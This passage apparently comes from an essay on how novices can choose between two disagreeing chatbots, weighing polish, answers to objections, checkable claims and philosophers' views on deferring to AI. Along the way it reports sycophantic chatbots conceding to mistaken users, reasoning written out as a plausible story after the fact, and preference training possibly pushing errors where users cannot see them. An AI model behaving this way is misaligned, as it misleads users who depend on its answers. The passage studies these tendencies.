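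Copies of one model are especially poor second opinions. Carro and colleagues instructed some AI judges to hold a true belief about the subject of a debate and others a false one, then had them discuss the debate in panels of seven. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of different models, but did not raise it in panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies (50.9% before, 48.1% after). The mixed panels also had judges with different invented backgrounds, so the choice of models may not explain the whole difference.

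In the panels of copies, outnumbered judges gave up right answers more often than wrong ones (25.8% of the time against 17.7% in panels of three). In mixed panels of three, they gave up right answers 18.7% of the time and wrong ones 25.8% of the time.

Users can also make a second chatbot's opinion less independent by telling it what the first one said or which answer they prefer, because it may simply agree. Asking afresh in a new conversation avoids this, but does not help when both chatbots have learned the same mistake. To catch a shared mistake, the user needs a source that does not depend on the pages the chatbots learned from, such as the original study of the dolphins.

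## Whether novices should still judge AI advisers by their explanations

Someone who gets different answers from two chatbots may well go with the one that explains itself better. This is a loose version of Goldman's advice to watch which expert does better in an exchange of arguments, and it rests on the following reasoning:

1. Novices can tell which of two advisers explains its answer better.
2. The adviser that explains better probably knows more about the subject.
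3. The adviser that knows more is more likely to be right about the question at hand.
4. Novices may therefore prefer the better explainer's answer.

The advice helps only if novices judge explanations well and good explanations go with right answers. Suppose that two chatbots disagree and exactly one is right. If a novice spots the better explainer with probability p, and the better explainer is right with probability v, the novice picks the right answer with probability:

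pv + (1 − p)(1 − v)

The second part of the formula covers novices who misjudge the explanations and end up with the right answer by luck.

| Novice spots the better explainer | Better explainer is right | Novice picks the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 90% | 58% |
| 80% | 70% | 62% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% |

### How the findings bear on each step

The evidence on whether novices can recognise a better explanation is mixed. People usually preferred a good psychological explanation to a circular one, but not when only the circular one mentioned the brain. The academics in Oliveira and colleagues' study judged correctness by how much detail an answer gave. Novices can apparently spot a muddled explanation, but irrelevant material easily misleads them. The philosopher Watson holds in *Expert Authority and Objectivity* (2025) that the public is not equipped to settle disagreements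 between experts at all.

The idea that the better explainer knows more has less support. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. In a study by Afolabi and colleagues, lay raters found ChatGPT's medical answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate.

The experiments by Jones and colleagues are more encouraging, at least for people who already have an opinion. When students disagreed with the AI and then talked to it, they accepted 81% of its right answers and 48% of its wrong ones. If half of its answers had been right, 63% of those they accepted would have been right. On questions that students had been unsure about, which is closer to a novice's position, 48% of the accepted answers would have been right under the same assumption, no better than chance.

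Most people would agree that a human expert who knows more is more likely to be right. This inference is weaker for chatbots because accuracy varies far more among one system's answers than between systems, as the Arena data showed. A user who correctly identifies the better system could still easily get the worse answer from it.

The argument's strength also depends on what "explains better" means. It could mean giving a more polished answer, leaving fewer objections unanswered, or building more of the explanation from claims a novice can check.

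### Polish

Novices can see whether an answer is fluent, well organised and confident, but these qualities are weak evidence of knowledge when they take almost no effort to produce.

Before chatbots, someone who wrote a clear account of a tax rule had usually spent time learning the rule. Smithson and Zweber (2024) write in *Reviving the Philosophical Dialogue with Large Language Models* that philosophy students can now produce work that at least looks like a good paper with minimal philosophical effort. Rousse and Scapini (2026) observe in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* that AI lets novices produce expert-level output in work done on computers. Such work may be good, but it no longer shows what the person who submitted it knows.

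*A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2026), a post on a news site for philosophers, goes further, arguing that an expert having written a text is itself evidence that the view in it deserves attention, and stronger evidence than if a language model had produced the same words. A paragraph about heart disease may therefore deserve less trust if it came from a chatbot than if a cardiologist wrote it, though it could deserve more if the chatbot had a better record. Either way, readers need to know something about the source as well as the text. The argument doesn't help them choose between two chatbots, since neither text has a human author.

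Anyone can also paste a clumsy answer into a chatbot and ask for a better-written version, which will look more expert without containing any more knowledge. Once nearly all advisers sound polished, as in the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, noticing polish should raise an undecided novice's confidence in an adviser only from 50% to 51%.

A complete lack of polish may still be a warning. Levy notes that he can easily tell when ChatGPT has broken down, because it produces obvious nonsense or nothing at all. However, a chatbot that is working normally can still give a wrong answer in fluent prose.

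### Unanswered objections

Under Goldman's own test, a novice ignores polish and checks which side left the other's points unanswered. The councillors in the bridge example could do this without knowing any engineering. But the result is informative only if advisers who know less run out of replies sooner.

In the philosophy master's thesis *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, DuVall (2026) argues that a language model can produce a true-sounding reply to almost any objection, whether or not the reply is true. A human expert who cannot find a reply worth defending will probably stay silent, so a quick and effective reply is a sign of expertise in humans. DuVall concludes that this test of expertise is uninformative for language models, not that they fail it.

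Some invented numbers illustrate how much weaker the test is for chatbots than for human witnesses. Suppose a knowledgeable human witness can reply to 95% of objections and an ignorant one to 40%. If a witness replies to four in a row, and each reply is independent of the others, the likelihood ratio is (0.95 ÷ 0.40)⁴, or about 32. A novice who was 50% confident that the witness was knowledgeable should then be 97% confident. If a knowledgeable chatbot can reply to 99% of objections and an ignorant one to 98%, four replies in a row give a ratio of only about 1.04, and the novice's confidence should rise from 50% to 51%.

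With the same numbers, an unanswered objection would still count against a chatbot, lowering the novice's confidence from 50% to 33%. But chatbots also fail to answer for reasons unrelated to knowledge. DuVall mentions the safeguards that make commercial systems decline some requests. A sycophantic chatbot may also concede a point just to agree with the user. Naveed and Fain's four versions of one chatbot were equally good at exam-style questions but differed greatly in how much they gave way to a mistaken user. Anyone who judged their expertise by how well they stood up to objections would have seen large differences when there were almost none.

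The debates that Khan and colleagues ran helped judges find the right answer. Both debaters were copies of the same model and had read the same story, so the judges cannot have succeeded by working out which debater was the greater expert. The debates therefore do not support Goldman, though they may seem to. They do show that an exchange of arguments can help a novice judge an answer even when it reveals nothing about the advisers.

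*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) suggests that AI systems also lack the signs by which people notice that a human expert is out of their depth, such as hesitation, self-doubt, incoherence and logical errors. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that human advisers were least persuasive when they defended a false answer they had rejected themselves. But Lange overstates the point if he means to include chatbots, which do make visible mistakes, such as the contradictory dates for China's college entrance exam. A fluent answer may still make readers less likely to look for these mistakes.

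### Claims a novice can check

An explanation may also be better because more of its claims are exoteric, meaning that a novice can check them. Someone who knows no tax law can still add up the figures in a chatbot's calculation, open the page it cites, and look up whether a deduction exists.

Suppose a good adviser gets 90% of its claims right and a poor one 60%. If a novice starts out 50% confident that an adviser is good, then checks three of its claims and finds all three right, the likelihood ratio is (0.9 ÷ 0.6)³, or about 3.4, and the novice's confidence should rise to 77%. If one of the three is wrong, it should fall to 36%. A novice can therefore learn far more from a few minutes of checking than from how polished the adviser sounds.

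Citations help novices judge an AI adviser only if the novices check them. In Search Arena, irrelevant citations helped an answer win votes almost as much as supporting ones did, and about a third of the participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment never opened an ordinary website.

The claims that a novice checks must also be representative of those the novice can't check. Suppose the poor adviser also gets 90% of the checkable claims right and makes its other mistakes where novices can't see them. Three correct claims then leave the novice's estimate at 50%, where it started. Preference training may push systems in this direction, because people can mark an answer down only for errors they notice. This follows from how the training works, but the studies of preference training described earlier did not measure it.

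True claims can also make a misleading case. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, belief in conspiracy theories rose somewhat even when the chatbot promoting them had been told to use only accurate arguments. Novices can protect themselves a little by choosing which claims to check, instead of checking only those the adviser offers proof for, but they can't choose to check facts that the adviser has left out.

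*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, proposes making explanations easier to test. On request, a system would list the evidence behind its conclusion and explain how it chose its sources and how much weight it gave to conflicting evidence. It would also state the conditions that would make its conclusion no longer hold. For example, a chatbot that recommends a fixed-rate mortgage might add that the advice is wrong for anyone who plans to sell within two years. A borrower can check whether that applies to them without knowing anything about interest rates.

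These explanations would also have to be faithful, which means describing how the system reached its answer. Marchal and colleagues cite evidence that the reasoning a model writes out can be a plausible story for an answer it had already reached. This is a bigger problem for novices, who can check only a few steps and have to guess about the rest. It matters less to a user who can check every step, because a sound argument supports its conclusion however it was produced.

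### Objections

Votes are the best evidence that people can choose well. Fradkin and colleagues found that users usually avoided answers with serious errors, but only slightly preferred a perfect answer to one with a minor error. Some of these users knew the subject, and the votes don't show whether people recognised the better answer from its explanation or because they already knew some of the facts. The votes therefore give novices good reason to reject an answer that seems badly wrong, but much less reason to trust their preference between two that seem sound.

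Clarity and tact also have value of their own, because people cannot use advice they don't understand and may ignore advice that offends them. In a later paper, Goldman (2018) defines expertise by what experts can do for laypeople with their special knowledge or skill. A clear adviser may therefore be the better choice even if it is somewhat less accurate.

Whether a clearer but less accurate chatbot is better depends on how much harm wrong advice does. Suppose one chatbot is right 90% of the time, but its user understands and follows only 70% of its answers. Another is right 80% of the time, and the user follows 90% of its answers. Out of 100 answers, the user follows 63 right and 7 wrong ones from the more accurate chatbot, and 72 right and 18 wrong ones from the clearer one. If wrong advice does no harm, the clearer chatbot is better. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one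 does good, the more accurate chatbot is slightly better, with a net benefit of 56 compared with 54. The clearer chatbot would therefore be a sensible choice for a recipe but not for a drug dose.

People can often get a clearer answer without switching to a less accurate chatbot. They can ask the more accurate one to explain its answer again in plainer language, though the new version may leave out a qualification.

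Guerrero raised most of the same worries about human experts in 2017. A coached witness can fool a jury, but coaching takes time and money, and some experts will not defend what they think is false. Developers train whole systems on human approval and then give the same system to millions of people. This is a difference of degree, and human experts are still hard to judge, so rejecting a chatbot's smooth explanation in favour of a smooth-talking human adviser does not solve the problem.

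Any single choice between two systems may also matter less as both improve. If one chatbot is right 80% of the time and another 60%, someone who picks the worse one gets 20 extra wrong answers in every 100. If they are right 97% and 95% of the time, the difference is two.

But people may also ask better systems more questions, and more important ones. If the worse of two chatbots is wrong 20 percentage points more often, someone who asks it ten questions a month gets two extra wrong answers, the same number as someone who asks a hundred when the gap is two points. The people in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments rarely declined to answer once they could ask an AI, even though it was nearly always wrong, so they may not be cautious when they need to be. Preference votes record which answer people liked, not what happened when they acted on it, so they cannot show whether the total harm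 from wrong choices is rising or falling.

### Philosophers on deferring to AI

Several philosophers have asked when people should believe an AI system without being able to judge its reasons. Some prefer to call such a system an epistemic authority, meaning a source that is much better placed than the user to know about a subject. *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (Majszak and Sartori, 2026) argues that a system can be a source of authority without being an expert. It replies to *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems* (Boisseau, 2026), which argues that laypeople's inability to see inside either AI systems or human experts is not enough reason to trust both in the same way.

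Lange thinks some AI systems could be authorities, and asks whether users should replace their own reasons with the system's verdict or add the verdict to them. The argument for replacing them is that a user who overrules a better judge will usually lose accuracy. Suppose a system is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and the user overrules it on 20. If the system was right on 15 of those 20, the user gets only 80 right.

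Lange nevertheless favours adding the verdict to the user's own reasons. A user may know something that the system did not consider, and the system's good record may lead the user to assume wrongly that it has considered everything. He also worries that people who always defer will lose the ability to notice mistakes. He therefore proposes that users defer to a reliable system by default, except in four situations:

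- the question lies outside the area in which people have tested the system
- there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors
- a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees
- the user has relevant reasons that the system probably did not consider

Under Lange's rule, a novice with two conflicting chatbots should stop deferring, but the rule doesn't determine which one to believe. Not deferring may be sensible if the novice can wait or ask someone else. Novices also have few reasons of their own to add, and Lange grants that replacing one's own reasons is most attractive for a layperson who has none. His disagreement with the opposing view therefore matters less for novices than for doctors or engineers. He also thought few existing systems would easily qualify as authorities, though some carefully tested systems for reading medical images came close.

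*The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell, 2026), another master's thesis, explicitly discusses choosing between two AI systems. Bell takes this problem from the philosopher Rico Hauswald, who calls it the "subject/2-AI" problem. Bell treats an AI system as if it were a human adviser, unless a difference between them affects the question. He argues that a conclusion about human advisers carries over to an AI system if three conditions hold: the system has features that resemble the human ones, those features are what make the conclusion true of humans, and no known difference breaks the connection.

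Bell applies three of Goldman's kinds of evidence to the choice between two AI systems: agreement among advisers, track records, and interests and biases. He doesn't mention the quality of arguments. He lists preference training as a difference between AI systems and people, but holds that it doesn't affect an adviser's role as a source of knowledge.

That may be right for track records, since a well-designed test measures accuracy however the system was trained, but it would be wrong for explanations. Preference training rewards explanations that people like, whether or not there is knowledge behind them, so it can break the connection Goldman's argument needs. Under Bell's own conditions, Goldman's advice about arguments does not apply to chatbots without new evidence.

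DuVall instead assesses language models against eleven criteria for recognising a credible expert, taken from Goldman, Grundmann and the philosopher Carlo Martini. They can in principle meet eight, including agreement with other experts, a good track record, consistency and the ability to teach. Of the remaining three, skill in answering objections is uninformative, freedom from bias is impossible for a model that has learned from human writing, and membership of the scientific community does not apply.

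DuVall counts a system that qualifies as an expert as at least minimally credible if it meets just one of the criteria. This is a low bar, as one of those criteria, the ability to teach, shows. DuVall reports Grundmann's dilemma about this criterion. If teaching means giving people real knowledge, it is a good sign of expertise, but novices cannot tell whether what they have learned is true. If it means making people feel that they have learned something, novices can recognise it, but teachers of phrenology could do that too. DuVall replies that a novice can check whether other experts accept what the teacher taught. In that case, the other experts' agreement, rather than the clarity of the explanation, justifies the novice's trust.

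DuVall also credits language models with knowing the limits of their knowledge, because GPT-5.2 searches the web when someone asks about events after its training data ends. This example is narrow, and in Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle, GPT-4.1's uncertainty barely distinguished its right moves from its wrong ones.

Other philosophers defend relying on AI without any explanation. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, supports the view that people can appropriately trust a system that nobody can explain if they have sound evidence from its past performance. *Of Opaque Oracles* makes a similar case with AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Scientists can rely on its predictions because researchers have tested them, even though nobody fully understands how it makes them.

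Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, explains why this might not be enough. On the usual view, scientists who depend on work they cannot check need to trust one another, and they can trust only those they can hold accountable. They cannot hold an AI system accountable in this way. One reply is that people can hold the system's testers accountable instead. A chatbot's smooth explanation cannot replace testing by accountable people.

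### Better judgement or better signals

Lange, Bell and DuVall all leave users with much to judge. Lange's approach requires users to notice when a question falls outside the area where a system is reliable, and Bell's requires them to weigh agreement and bias. Levy's criticism of Goldman therefore applies to all three. It can take medical knowledge to see that a question about a rare drug interaction differs from the questions on which a medical chatbot did well, and novices who had that knowledge would need less help choosing an adviser.

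Levy would rather change the signals people already respond to, so that the source that looks more trustworthy is more often the reliable one. He wants reliable news sources to reach more people, real experts to be more visible than charlatans, and widely trusted institutions to endorse well-tested claims. Applied to chatbots, his proposal would mean that a system could not gain prominence or official endorsement just by being well liked. He would want to prevent cases like Llama 4 Maverick's LMArena score, which came from votes on a version the public could not download.

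Marchal and colleagues also argue that trustworthiness comes partly from institutions. Peer review, professional rewards for honesty and penalties for dishonesty make human experts more credible. Marchal and colleagues want comparable arrangements for AI, including secure digital credentials that identify a system's developer and version, and records of where its claims came from. They suggest that when two trustworthy systems disagree, a third could examine the records and decide between them.

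Adding a third system to assess the other two may only raise the question of whether to trust the third. Levy makes this objection to Goldman's "meta-experts", since people who can't agree on which experts to trust are unlikely to agree on who should assess them. A third chatbot may also share the mistakes of the other two. Records would help more if independent people could inspect them. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* favours this kind of human checking, and warns against treating AI systems as better at passing on information than the people who now do it. It proposes that the human intermediaries citizens rely on for trustworthy information should keep challenging one another.

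Levy admits that his plan would be hard to carry out without giving governments, companies or individuals too much power over what people believe. The plan also offers little to someone choosing between two chatbots today. For that person, checking a few claims is still worth the effort, although Levy is right that it will not settle the hardest disputes. The main attraction of his approach is that novices, who would still have to decide which testing body to trust, could do so once instead of judging a new explanation every time they asked a question.
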